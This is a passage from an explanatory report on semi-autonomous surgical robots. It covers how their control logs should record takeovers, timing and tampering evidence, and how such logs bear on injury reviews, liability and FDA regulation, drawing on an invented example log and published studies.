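| 7 | 10:42:35.900 | Surgeon | Manual control begins: handle direction and grip match |
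| 8 | 10:42:36.700 | Surgeon | Surgeon presses cutting pedal for 0.5 s |
| 9 | 10:42:38.100 | Surgeon | Surgeon presses event marker: bleeding from artery |
| 10 | 11:20:05.000 | None | Reviewer's note: blood first visible on video at 10:42:37.000 |

The takeover time was 2.9 seconds, from line 3 to line 7. The robot kept cutting for the first 1.3 seconds, so the hook could have travelled 2.6 mm after the robot's request for help. A log that gave only the takeover time would not show that cutting continued after the request.

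Line 4 shows that somebody pressed a button, but not that the surgeon understood the problem. Line 6 matters because nobody was commanding the hook for about a second and a half, and in a log with only the values "robot" and "surgeon", that time would be attributed to one of them.

The robot has no sensor for injury, so a person has to add the injury to the record. The reviewer's note appears in the record at the time it was written and refers back to the earlier moment. Inserting it between lines 8 and 9 would make it look as though somebody had noticed the blood at once.

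### What surgical robots already store

Teleoperated robots record some of these fields. *Temporal clustering of surgical activities in robot-assisted surgery* (2017) used eight on-off signals from a da Vinci Si, an older model: camera control, the clutch on each hand control, electrical cutting, whether each of three arms was following the surgeon, and whether the surgeon's head was in the console. The arm-following and head signals come closest to recording control transitions. The robot also produced a stream of 212 numbers describing the positions of its controls, arms and camera.

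Researchers have collected such data on a large scale. *Validation of expected objective performance indicators in surgical data analysis* (2026) uses data from 1,016 operations with the da Vinci Xi, including 244 gallbladder removals. The data include the motion of all four arms, as well as clutch and energy events. Surgeons teleoperated these robots, so the data need no field for the robot's plan or confidence.

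The da Vinci Research Kit, the laboratory version, gives users more of the raw data. *Robot-assisted ex vivo neobladder reconstruction* (2022) lists positions, velocities, forces, joint torques, sensor readings, system information and endoscope images. But the researchers still had an annotator watch the video and divide the operation into phases. Motion data show where an instrument went but not which step the movement belonged to, so a semi-autonomous robot should log the name of each step as it begins.

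### What a hospital can read

A manufacturer may hold a detailed record that the hospital can't easily open. According to Intuitive's 2018 data sheet *Da Vinci OnSite*, a connected da Vinci uploads its system logs to the company after each procedure, and the company's engineers can also read them during an operation. Intuitive advertises that hospital staff no longer have to relay log information by telephone, so they can evidently see some of it themselves.

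This connection carries only logs and event messages. Intuitive repeated in 2023 that it carries no patient data, pictures or video. That protects privacy, but it means the manufacturer holds the event messages and the hospital holds any video, so somebody has to match the two after an injury.

Researchers have met the same barrier. *Acquisition and usage of robotic surgical data for machine learning analysis* (Hashemi, Svendsen and colleagues, 2023) describes dVLogger, a device that records da Vinci video at 30 frames a second, and motion and events 50 times a second. It is available only with permission, so the Danish team plugged video capture cards into the back of the console. They recorded 94 videos of operations on pigs, and their software counted events by recognising symbols on the surgeon's screen, such as the four-sided arrow that appears on the da Vinci Xi when the surgeon uses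 the clutch.

This method can recover only what the manufacturer displays, but it suggests a cheap safeguard for semi-autonomous robots. If the screen always displayed symbols showing who controlled each instrument, and the recording included them, the hospital would have a second record of every control transition, independent of the manufacturer's log.

The da Vinci 5 gives hospitals more data. In *Quantitative Visualization of Console Behavior During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy*, Umezawa, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) reviewed two patients' prostate operations through My Intuitive, the manufacturer's online service. The service showed how often the surgeon used the clutches and cutting pedals, how far the instruments travelled and how hard they pulled, alongside synchronised video.

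The service still simplifies the data by showing any force above 6.5 N as "≥ 6.5 N", so a pull of 7 N looks the same as one of 15 N. In the second patient, one instrument spent 7.7% of its time in that top category. Umezawa and colleagues stress that 6.5 N is a reporting limit, with no evidence that tissue tears at that force. To assess whether a particular pull had caused an injury, a reviewer would need the original measurement.

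Researchers who have detailed recordings may still depend on the manufacturer to interpret them. In *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (2026), annotators matched the video with time-stamped data from Intuitive's recorder, and the company's proprietary algorithms turned the data into measures such as the distance the arms travelled. The hospital should be able to export the control log entries themselves in a documented format.

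### Recorders for the whole operating room

Some hospitals have installed recorders that capture the team as well as the operation, the best known being the OR Black Box. *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room* (2020) describes a version in Amsterdam with ceiling cameras, microphones and a feed from the anaesthesia monitor. The system removes personal identifiers, then synchronises and encrypts the streams, and a researcher sends the encrypted recordings to a contractor in Canada. At the Ottawa Hospital, expert raters and software analyse the recordings, according to *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* (2021).

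These recorders can pick up things a robot can't, such as an unanswered question from the surgeon or a fall in blood pressure. *The OR black box in urology* (2026) cites first-year data with a median of 20 errors per operation, far more than a team would probably write down.

The published descriptions don't mention the robot's control state. A video of the room might show a surgeon sitting at the console with both hands on the handles, which looks the same whether the surgeon or the robot is moving the instruments. The video and a record of the control state would be most useful together, timestamped by a shared clock.

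The Amsterdam recordings were for team debriefing and would suit a control log less well. They ran from the final check before the operation to the check at the end, so they would miss a fault that occurred earlier, while staff were setting up the robot. Identifiers were also removed, which makes it harder to find one patient's recording months later unless the hospital keeps a separate key linking recordings to patients.

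### Named transitions in UN Regulation 157

Car manufacturers already have to record specific types of control transition. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. Each car must have a recorder to establish how the system and the driver interacted. Many of the recorded events have close equivalents in surgery.

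| Event the car must store | Equivalent in surgery |
|---|---|
| The driver activates the system | The surgeon starts an automated step or hands control back |
| The driver switches the system off, or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating | The surgeon presses stop, or takes over through the handles |
| The system asks the driver to take over, with the reason | Takeover request, with the reason |
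| The system reduces or suppresses the driver's input | A virtual fixture resists or blocks the surgeon's movement |
| The system starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk, for instance when the driver doesn't respond | The robot halts and enters its safe state |
| The system starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre | The software starts or ends a protective stop |
| A severe fault occurs in the system or the vehicle | A fault occurs in the software, an arm or the power supply |
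| The car detects a collision | Injury, which the robot usually can't detect |
| The system starts, ends or abandons a lane change | The robot starts, ends or abandons a surgical step |

The reason for a change of control is as useful to record as the change itself. In an automated vehicle, the recorder must distinguish a takeover request caused by something the system could foresee, such as an approaching motorway exit, from one caused by an unexpected event, a system failure or an absent driver. A surgical log could likewise show whether the surgeon took over as planned, before the duct was cut, or after a clip slipped.

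In a car's record of control transitions, each entry must give the event, its reason where there is one, the date, and the time to the nearest second. The software version in use at the time must also be identifiable. The data must be readable through the car's standard diagnostic port, even when the main power supply is unavailable, and the manufacturer must explain how to access it. Hospitals would benefit from the same arrangement for surgical robots.

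The regulation is an incomplete model for surgery. It doesn't require an entry when the driver acknowledges a request, and its list has no entries for the system's plan or confidence, or for separate control of several arms.

Newer rules for cars add more detail. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. An April correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The forum amended the recording provisions again before adopting the rules, so the final requirement may differ.

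In the invented log, the same window around the surgeon's event marker would be just long enough to include the first warning. But a surgical injury may not set off a trigger the way a collision jolts a car's sensors, and a nicked duct may go unnoticed for days. A surgical robot that saved details only after a trigger would lose them in those cases, so it should keep the record of the whole operation.

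### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed giving robots the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Winfield and colleagues call the recorder "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to use such a robot without one.

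Several of its fields would fit a surgical robot with little change:

- the demanded and actual position of each motor;
- the robot's decision about what to do next, with a reason;
- commands from the user, such as "Halt", and the robot's replies;
- sound and camera images;
- the robot's own time, in case its clock disagrees with the recorder's.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder. This is a sensible rule for surgery because a fault in the recorder, such as a full memory card, shouldn't then freeze an arm or otherwise affect the robot's movements.

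The draft makes every field in the robot's operational records optional except times and a checksum, so a robot could comply without storing a single movement or decision. It also has no dedicated field for who is in control. A reader would have to infer that from commands such as "Halt" and "Run", which would be unreliable if the surgeon took over by moving a handle. A surgical log needs to name the transitions, as Regulation 157 does, and record what the robot was trying to do, which the ethical black box covers better.

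The worked example in the draft also shows why entries need numbers. A "Run" command appears between records from 08:40:36 and 08:40:40 but is timed at 08:40:27.1, the same as the earlier "Halt". This is probably a typing error. In a real log, the entry numbers would show that "Run" came later, despite the wrong time.

### Clocks and sampling rates

The robot, the video recorder and the anaesthesia monitor may each have their own clock, and the differences between these clocks matter more than whether any of them shows the right time of day. A typical electronic clock can gain or lose about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, so it could be wrong by nearly a minute after a month without correction.

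In the invented log, blood appears on the video 0.3 seconds after the surgeon presses the cutting pedal. If the video clock is half a second fast, the blood actually appeared 0.2 seconds before the surgeon pressed the pedal. Regulation 157 allows an error of one second either way, which is too loose for surgery because two recorders that each met the standard could reverse the order of events up to two seconds apart.

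The devices can take their time from one source over the hospital's network. Staff can also check that the times match by creating a signal that appears in both records, such as a test stop that lights a symbol on the screen. Suppose the robot's clock is 0.4 seconds ahead of the video at the start of an operation and 0.7 seconds ahead three hours later. If it drifted steadily, it was 0.6 seconds ahead after two hours, and a reviewer can subtract 0.6 seconds from the robot's times at that point.

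Sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Between measurements, an instrument moves:

distance = speed / sampling rate

| Recorder | Sampling rate | Movement between samples at 10 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical black box, suggested default for motion | 0.5 per second | 20 mm |
| Planned rate for car crash recorders | 10 per second | 1 mm |
| dVLogger, motion data | 50 per second | 0.2 mm |
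| Raven II research robot | 1,000 per second | 0.01 mm |

The rate for cars comes from a UN working group, which in March 2026 chose 10 measurements a second over 2. According to GlobalAutoRegs, industry objected to the burden, while regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents. The Raven II figure comes from Yasar and colleagues, who used timestamps to match the robot's motion data to video at 30 frames a second. There were about 33 motion records per video frame.

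Fifty measurements a second seems a reasonable minimum for recording motion, though nobody appears to have tested what rate reviewers need. In the earlier stopping example, the instrument came to rest 0.15 seconds after the command. Ten measurements a second would give only one or two during that stop, while 50 would give seven or eight. At that higher rate, the 57-millisecond average window that Yasar and Alemzadeh found for suturing errors would span about three measurements.

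The robot should log every button press and change of control when it happens, whatever the sampling rate, because a brief one can fall between two measurements.

### How long the record lasts

Both models from outside surgery overwrite their oldest entries when the memory is full. For cars, UN experts estimated that 2,500 entries would cover about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day. Surgery can produce entries much faster. In the first of Umezawa's two patients, the surgeon used the clutches and energy pedals 2,863 times in 166 minutes. If a surgical robot recorded each use in a 2,500-entry memory, it would overwrite the earliest entries before the operation ended.

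One solution is to keep routine inputs and control transitions in separate files, so that entries for pedal presses can't displace a takeover request. Storage needn't be a serious obstacle. Recording the da Vinci Si's 212 numbers 50 times a second, at four bytes each, would take about 460 megabytes for a three-hour operation. At 1,000 times a second, it would take about 9 gigabytes. Video might need a similar amount, depending on its quality.

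The robot should copy the complete log to the hospital's storage after each operation, because the next patient's data might otherwise overwrite it before a complication appears. A narrowed bile duct, for example, may take months to cause symptoms. If part of the copy fails, the log should record the gap, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake missing data for an uneventful period.

### Making changes detectable

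After an injury, the hospital, the surgeon and the manufacturer may all have an interest in what the log contains. Regulation 157 requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as erasing data, but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

The ethical black box gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If a storage fault changes the record, the code no longer matches. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which detects accidental changes well but offers little protection against deliberate ones, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new code for it.

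Hash chaining makes a secret edit harder. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code, in such a way that nobody can practically find different data with the same code. The software calculates the code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *entryᵢ* is the current entry, *hᵢ* is its code and *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous entry's code. If somebody changes line 5 of the invented log from 10:42:34.300 to 10:42:33.300, so that the surgeon seems to have pressed stop a second earlier, the code for line 5 no longer matches. If they replace that code, the code for line 6 no longer matches, and so on to line 10.

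Somebody with full access to the log could recalculate every code from line 5 onwards and produce a consistent false chain. The robot therefore has to send the latest code to a computer outside that person's control, ideally after every control transition. The code is a few dozen characters long and doesn't disclose the patient's data. A reviewer can later recalculate the chain and compare it with the saved codes.

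Codes saved elsewhere also make it possible to detect lines deleted from the end of the log. If someone deleted lines 9 and 10 of a ten-line log, the first eight lines would still form a valid chain, but the last code wouldn't match the saved one.

Hash chaining can't correct an entry that was wrong when the robot wrote it. If a faulty sensor indicated that the hook had stopped when it was still moving, the chain would preserve the mistake, and a reviewer would need the video to find it.

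## What can the record show after a patient is harmed, and who is responsible?

A control log can show who or what was commanding an instrument when a patient was injured. That doesn't always identify the cause, because a robot may damage a vessel that starts to bleed only after the surgeon has taken over. The log also doesn't settle who is responsible, because that depends on what each party could have done to prevent the injury.

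No published case appears to use a surgical robot's own log to explain an injury. The real cases described here come from teleoperated surgery and from recordings of the operating room.

### Reconstructing an injury

The hospital should first copy the robot's log, the video and the anaesthesia record, before anyone updates the robot's software or uses it on another patient. Some of the data may already be missing. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, a study from Kobe University Hospital in Japan, reports that 34 of 132 consecutive prostate operations with the Hinotori robot lacked complete motion logs for the stage being studied, mainly because of network faults soon after the hospital adopted the robot. A robot should therefore keep its own copy of the data until the hospital confirms that the transfer is complete.

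The reviewer then aligns the clocks, as described earlier, and notes how uncertain the correction is. The reviewer combines the records into one timeline, keeping measurements separate from conclusions. For example, a measurement showing that the surgeon pressed the cutting pedal is not enough on its own to conclude that the surgeon cut the artery.

The reviewer can look for the moment of injury, which may come before any blood is visible, and establish whether the surgeon or the robot controlled each instrument at that moment and in the seconds before. The review should go back at least to the first warning, which may have been the first chance to prevent the injury.

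The last step is to compare what the robot had computed with what the surgeon could see. If the robot's confidence score fell two seconds before the display changed, the surgeon couldn't have acted on the drop during that time. The reviewer also knows how the operation ended, which makes early signs look more obvious than they were. One remedy is to show another surgeon, who doesn't know the outcome, the video up to the takeover request and ask what they would do.

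### What the invented log settles

In the invented log, a robot was clearing tissue from the cystic artery with a hook when smoke clouded the view, and the robot requested a takeover. The surgeon stopped it, took control and pressed the cutting pedal 0.3 seconds before blood appeared on the video.

In the five seconds before the blood appeared, the robot controlled the hook for 2.37 seconds, nobody did for 1.53 seconds, and the surgeon did for 1.10 seconds. A reviewer who checked only who was in control when the blood appeared would name the surgeon and might miss the robot's part in the bleeding.

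At least three explanations fit the log:

- The surgeon's cut opened the artery.
- The robot's hook had already burned the artery, and the weakened wall gave way a few seconds later.
- The hook tore the artery when the surgeon began to move it, before pressing the pedal.

If the video clock was more than 0.3 seconds fast, the blood appeared before the surgeon pressed the pedal, which rules out the first explanation. Motion data could show how close the robot's hook came to the artery, but smoke hid the artery, so the reviewer would have to estimate its position from clearer pictures taken before or afterwards.

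| Question | What the record settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot give a warning? | Yes, 5.8 s before blood appeared, with a takeover request 1.8 s later | Whether it had already damaged the artery |
| Did the robot stop when told to? | Yes, the hook moved only 0.12 mm after the command | Why the software let it go on cutting after the request |
| Did the surgeon respond? | Yes, by acknowledging the request after 0.9 s and pressing stop after 1.3 s | Whether the surgeon understood the alarm |
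| Could the surgeon see the artery before cutting? | The video shows how much smoke remained | Where the surgeon was looking |

An interview might help establish whether the surgeon understood the alarm. The reviewer should hold it soon after the operation and before showing the surgeon the log, which could change what the surgeon remembers. Earlier log entries may also help. If the surgeon had dismissed ten false alarms that morning, they may have pressed the acknowledge button out of habit.

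The log also gives reason to question the robot's design, because halting at the takeover request would have avoided the last 2.6 mm of the robot's cutting, and halting at the first warning would have avoided 6.2 mm. The surgeon took longer to press stop than the average participant in the button experiment described earlier, but those participants were already holding the button, so there is little reason to call this surgeon slow.

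### What real recordings have explained

Stanford Hospital in California runs OR Black Box recorders around the clock in four operating rooms. AAMC's *Why every operating room needs a black box*, an opinion article in favour of the technology, describes two events that staff reviewed using the recordings.

In one case, a patient's heart stopped when the team pumped carbon dioxide into her abdomen at the start of a stomach operation. More than 20 people helped save her. The team could use the recording to review who called for help, when it arrived and how long it took to stabilise her. The recording did not show why her heart had stopped, and the cause remained unclear.

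In the other case, the nurses' count suggested that a needle was missing. The team searched the room and took an X-ray before closing the patient's incisions. The recording later showed that somebody had opened a packet of needles during a shift change, and nurses from both shifts had added it to the count. The hospital then clarified who records additions.

The recording explained the needle case because the mistake was an action that a camera could capture, whereas the cause of the cardiac arrest was inside the patient. A surgical injury can have both kinds of cause, so a complete log and video may still not explain it.

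Other reviews have less evidence. In *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, a study of 295 operations with the Senhance robot, investigators judged that the robot was the "probable" cause of a bladder injury and that five other complications were unrelated to the robot. A log of commanded and measured movements could help investigators determine the cause of such an injury.

Such a log could also be useful in court. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* lists a $700,000 settlement over a gallbladder removal in which a da Vinci arm reportedly moved spontaneously and tore the patient's liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use. A log showing that the arm moved without a command would support the allegation of a malfunction, while a record of a matching movement of the surgeon's handle would be evidence against it.

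The time at which the robot was disconnected can be important. In a lawsuit over a 2008 prostate operation, the plaintiff's lawyers argued that inadequate training by Intuitive had contributed to complications that killed a man. According to The Robot Report, the company's lawyers said the injuries happened after the robotic part of the operation, when the robot was unplugged. According to CVN's *Josette Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical Inc* (2013), the trial jury found no negligence by the company, though an appeal followed. A log could show when the team disconnected the robot, but showing when the injury happened would require video or medical evidence.

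### Access to the manufacturer's log

After an injury, the manufacturer may be defending itself in court while holding the most detailed evidence. There seems to be no published court ruling on access to a surgical robot's logs, but a dispute could arise over the confidence estimates, alarm thresholds and software rules. A reviewer needs these to compare what the surgeon saw with what the robot computed, but they are also what a manufacturer is most likely to regard as trade secrets.

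An independent expert could examine the confidential data under a court order or contract, while the patient, surgeon and hospital all receive the same copy of the basic timeline. The manufacturer's engineers could help interpret the entries, but they shouldn't choose which ones to release.

Hospitals are in the best position to demand this before they buy the robot. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) proposes standard contract terms, modelled on those used in international trade, to divide responsibilities among the parties. Such terms could also specify who keeps the log, who can read it and how soon the manufacturer must hand it over.

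Confidentiality can protect patients and staff, but it can also keep evidence from an injured patient. Stanford's system blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes recordings after 30 days. The AAMC article's author believes that federal protections for quality-improvement work prevent the recordings from being used in lawsuits, and says nobody had used them in court at the time of writing. If a hospital kept its only control log under similar rules, it might learn from an injury without being able to tell the patient who or what had made the cut. It could also delete the log before a narrowed bile duct caused symptoms.

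It would be better to keep the control log with the patient's medical record and treat recordings of the team separately. The log can show who commanded the hook without including anyone's face or conversation.

### Surgeons' fear of surveillance

Some doctors and nurses have boycotted operating-room recorders, and at one hospital people turned the cameras round or unplugged them, according to MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us*. Removing names and blurring faces doesn't make the recordings fully anonymous, because colleagues may still recognise one another.

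*Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of opinions here, from a survey of 699 professionals and 132 patients in France.

| Opinion | Surgical staff | Anaesthesia staff |
|---|---|---|
| Recording could serve surveillance and control by superiors | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Others could use the data against professionals | 78.2% | 76.2% |
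| Would feel mistrustful about working in a recorded room | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Want clear rules on data ownership and permitted uses | 97.5% | 98.4% |

Most of these professionals had never worked with such a recorder, so their answers mainly reflect expectations. Of the patients, 84.8% supported recording. Patients who had experienced complications were more likely to want recordings available as legal evidence (70.2% versus 47.1% of the others). The researchers recruited patients through patient associations, and more than a third had experienced complications, so patients in general may be less supportive.

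The fear that recordings will be used in lawsuits has some basis. In CRICO's *Legal Report Should Video Cameras Be in Operating Rooms*, a lawyer who defends doctors calls a videotape "priceless" to a plaintiff's lawyer, though she doesn't advise against recording. Recordings can also be misused. Healthcare Facilities Today's *San Diego hospital accused of reinstalling secret cameras in ORs* describes a hospital that installed cameras to catch drug thieves and later released clips of women undergoing obstetric surgery.

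A control log is less intrusive than a camera, but a manager could still use it to rank surgeons by how quickly they answer takeover requests. This might encourage surgeons to take over before they understand the problem. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) warns that continuous recording and evaluation may also discourage teams from accepting high-risk patients.

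Hospitals could limit access to reviews of injuries, malfunctions and near misses, and record who opens them. They shouldn't promise staff that the reviews will stay out of court, because a judge may order their release. The log can also protect a surgeon, for instance by showing a prompt response to a takeover request.

### Does the surgeon answer for everything?

The traditional view is that the surgeon is ultimately responsible for the patient, whoever or whatever carries out each step. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* broadly supports this view but notes that the anaesthetist is sometimes the one responsible. It predicts that clinicians will keep overall responsibility as robots take on more tasks. That way, the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation and the team knows whose orders to follow.

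The article, published in May 2026, also warns that AI could weaken this chain of command. If software gives the whole team the same information and recommends what to do, people may become unsure who is in charge, especially in an emergency. To prevent this, the article proposes that the software offer options with estimated chances of success. The surgeon would choose or modify one, and the rest of the team would receive instructions based on that decision.

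Restricting operational information to the main decision-makers, as that proposal would, is risky. According to the article itself, surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker can cause catastrophes by ignoring colleagues' concerns. A nurse who can't see the robot's request for help can't alert a surgeon who has missed it. One person can command the team while everyone can see who controls the instruments and anyone can call for a halt.

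Holding only the surgeon responsible also gives a manufacturer less reason to fix a poor design. In the invented log's case, the surgeon could be held responsible for the bleeding, and the next version of the robot could still keep cutting after a takeover request.

### Dividing responsibility

Another approach is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues explain that a manufacturer can be liable when a malfunction harms a patient, and that a surgeon or another team member can be liable when incorrect use causes the harm. Autonomy makes this distinction harder to apply. The surgeon may choose a task that the robot carries out badly, or make a harmful movement while following a path that the robot chose.

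Intuitive (2024) says that it trains surgeons to use its technology but can't authorise them to operate, which is the hospital's job. A hospital might therefore also share responsibility for a failed takeover if it let a surgeon who had never practised taking over supervise the robot.

Courts can already divide blame among several parties when a patient is harmed after robotic surgery. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* describes a US case in which a patient died of sepsis after staff missed a bowel leak from a robotic hysterectomy. The verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital, and awarded $1.2 million in damages. The robot was teleoperated, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat a decision made by software.

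The weakness of this approach is that injuries don't always involve an obvious malfunction. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues say that when nobody reports a malfunction, liability shifts almost automatically to the surgeon. In the invented case, the robot did what its designers had programmed it to do, so the surgeon may be blamed by default unless the review examines that design.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

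The log can help identify such cases. In the earlier example of a tool moving towards a vessel 5 mm away, the average person would have reacted too late, so it would be unfair to blame a surgeon for failing to stop the tool. But a surgeon who ignored a clear warning for 20 seconds, or set the robot to an unsafe speed, had a real chance to prevent the injury.

### Meaningful human control

*Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to decide whether a surgeon had such a chance. It borrows the idea of meaningful human control from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 argued that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, isn't meaningfully in control. Similarly, a surgeon needs enough time and information to judge a robot's plan before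 approving it.

What the surgeon needs depends on what the robot does. If it resists or corrects the surgeon's movements, the surgeon must be able to override it. If it performs a step alone, the surgeon must be able to monitor it and intervene promptly, which takes closer attention in soft tissue than in bone. If it makes its own plan, the surgeon must also understand the reasons for the plan and be able to compare it with the alternatives.

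Ficuciello and colleagues argue that a surgeon might be responsible for harm caused by an autonomous robot if they failed to supervise it properly and more careful supervision might have prevented the harm. Evidence that the surgeon supervised the robot properly could clear them and direct attention to other people, such as the robot's designers.

In the invented case, responsibility depends on how the artery was injured. If the robot burned it before the surgeon could reasonably have stopped the robot, more careful supervision wouldn't have helped. The first warning came earlier, but the robot's confidence was still above the threshold for a takeover request, so its designers had treated continuing as acceptable. If the surgeon's cut opened the artery while smoke still hid it, the surgeon bears much more responsibility. The robot had halted, no bleeding was visible, and the surgeon could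 probably have waited for the smoke to clear, but pressed the cutting pedal 0.8 seconds after taking control.

Requiring human approval can also harm patients. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that a robot might one day treat severe bleeding, such as from a burst aneurysm, faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. They propose considering a special level of autonomy that would let the robot act without approval in limited emergency tasks. It would be unfair to hold the surgeon responsible for a decision they could not block, so the manufacturer and the hospital would have to accept more responsibility in advance.

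If automation lets less experienced surgeons perform difficult operations, they may be unable to judge whether the robot is doing the work correctly. They would then lack meaningful control even though they could stop the robot, because they wouldn't know when to stop it.

*A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) argues that surgeons will have more oversight to do as robots perform more of the operation. It also cautions against placing a disproportionate burden on any one party. A hospital that expects closer oversight therefore has to give surgeons the training and time for it.

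### What patients want to know

*Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* asked people who had recently had surgery how they would feel about a robot performing some steps. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee contacted 572 patients and interviewed 50 by video between April and July 2025. Of those interviewed, 23 knew that their surgery had involved a robot. Interviews typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes and combined open questions with rating scales. The researchers coded the transcripts for common themes.

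Overall, 56% of respondents were highly willing to have semi-autonomous surgery (one of the top two points on a five-point scale). In the main results, 43% were highly willing if the robot controlled the instruments (the abstract gives 46%), and 14% if it controlled decisions that could cause a disability.

Some participants wanted to know who or what was performing each step, and compared this to wanting to be told that a trainee would take part. When asked what they needed to know before consenting, 98% chose how the robot would be used, 78% the type of control it would have, and 74% how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. All expected the surgeon to be in the room. Some worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to take over.

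The participants were patients at one medical centre who answered questions about a hypothetical operation. The interviewers described some benefits of semi-autonomous surgery beforehand, which may have made participants more favourable to it. The list of 18 information topics didn't include access to the control log after an injury, so the study can't show how many patients would want it.

In the opinion article *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026), the surgeon Lenworth Jacobs similarly argues that patients giving consent must understand who or what is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Before surgery, a surgeon can explain only which steps the robot is expected to perform. Takeovers may change that during the operation, so the hospital could afterwards use the control log to give the patient a short list of who or what performed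 each step.

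## What do regulators require for takeover and logging?

No regulator in the United States or the European Union appears to have set a maximum takeover time for surgical robots or a standard format for their control logs. EU law will require high-risk AI systems to have a way to be stopped and to log events automatically, but these requirements won't apply to surgical robots until August 2028. In the United States, the FDA judges each robot on the evidence its manufacturer submits, and its new draft guidance mainly covers teleoperated robots.

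### The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026

FDA's device centre published the draft on 24 September 2026, according to its list of updates, *CDRH New* (2026). Medmarc believes it is the centre's first formal guidance on surgical robots. The draft recommends what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell one. FDA guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way, and the draft may still change.

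*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the main topics of the 50-page draft, including system stability and latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, visualization, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. Several affect takeover. For example, latency, the delay between a command and the robot's response, adds to the stopping distance. Kelly's list has no separate entry for stop controls, alarms or control logs, though the draft could cover them under motion control or software.

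An earlier FDA review of Hominis, a robot with jointed arms for gynaecological surgery, shows the kind of evidence manufacturers submit on delay and faults. In the tests reproduced by Innolitics, the manufacturer measured latency in each direction of movement and how fast the arm's tip drooped after a single fault. Droop matters during a halt because a sinking arm pulls on whatever it is holding. Hominis passed the latency test, but the figure is blacked out in the public copy, so a hospital can't tell what delay the FDA accepted.

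### Where semi-autonomous robots fit

Medmarc says the draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner and excludes autonomous and remotely teleoperated ones. The FDA says some recommendations may still be relevant to the excluded robots.

Semi-autonomous surgery does not fit this division well. A robot that clips a duct while a surgeon watches is supervised, which suggests that the draft covers it, but it is also working autonomously during that step, which suggests that the draft does not. The recommendations on latency and position control should be easy to apply to semi-autonomous robots, since an arm has to stop promptly whether the surgeon or the software is moving it. Handover is different, because a purely teleoperated robot never hands control to the surgeon, so its manufacturer has no handover to test.

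The FDA's concerns about autonomy are clearer in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), an FDA official's presentation to a military health meeting in August. Agler warns that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it. Users who interact less with a device may also lose awareness of the patient's condition, or defer to the machine when it is wrong. Her suggested remedies include human factors testing, bench tests, animal and clinical studies, and algorithm validation. The presentation covers devices from insulin pumps to surgical robots and sets no passing thresholds for these tests and studies.

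Autonomy can also change how much evidence the FDA requires. A manufacturer can usually sell a moderate-risk (Class II) device after showing it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A high-risk (Class III) device generally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Agler says a Class II device may need premarket approval once it gains autonomy.

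The FDA cleared TSolution One, which mills bone by itself, without requiring premarket approval. Agler also shows Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose software moves the camera to keep a chosen instrument centred in the picture. If the camera moves the wrong way, the surgeon can lose the view, but the camera doesn't cut anything.

Guidance for other automated devices may also apply. Agler mentions the FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control, in which a machine adjusts a treatment such as ventilation or anaesthesia based on the patient's measurements. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the draft guidance covered the user interface, safety features and human factors testing, and quoted the FDA's warning that "reducing clinician involvement can incur new types of hazards". An anaesthetist who has to resume manual control of a ventilator faces some of the same difficulties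 as a surgeon at takeover.

### How a manufacturer could test takeover

In an FDA review, takeover is most likely to come up under human factors testing. The FDA issued final guidance in 2026 on what manufacturers should submit about this testing. Its 2016 human factors guidance defines a critical task as one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. A takeover during bleeding would clearly meet that definition.

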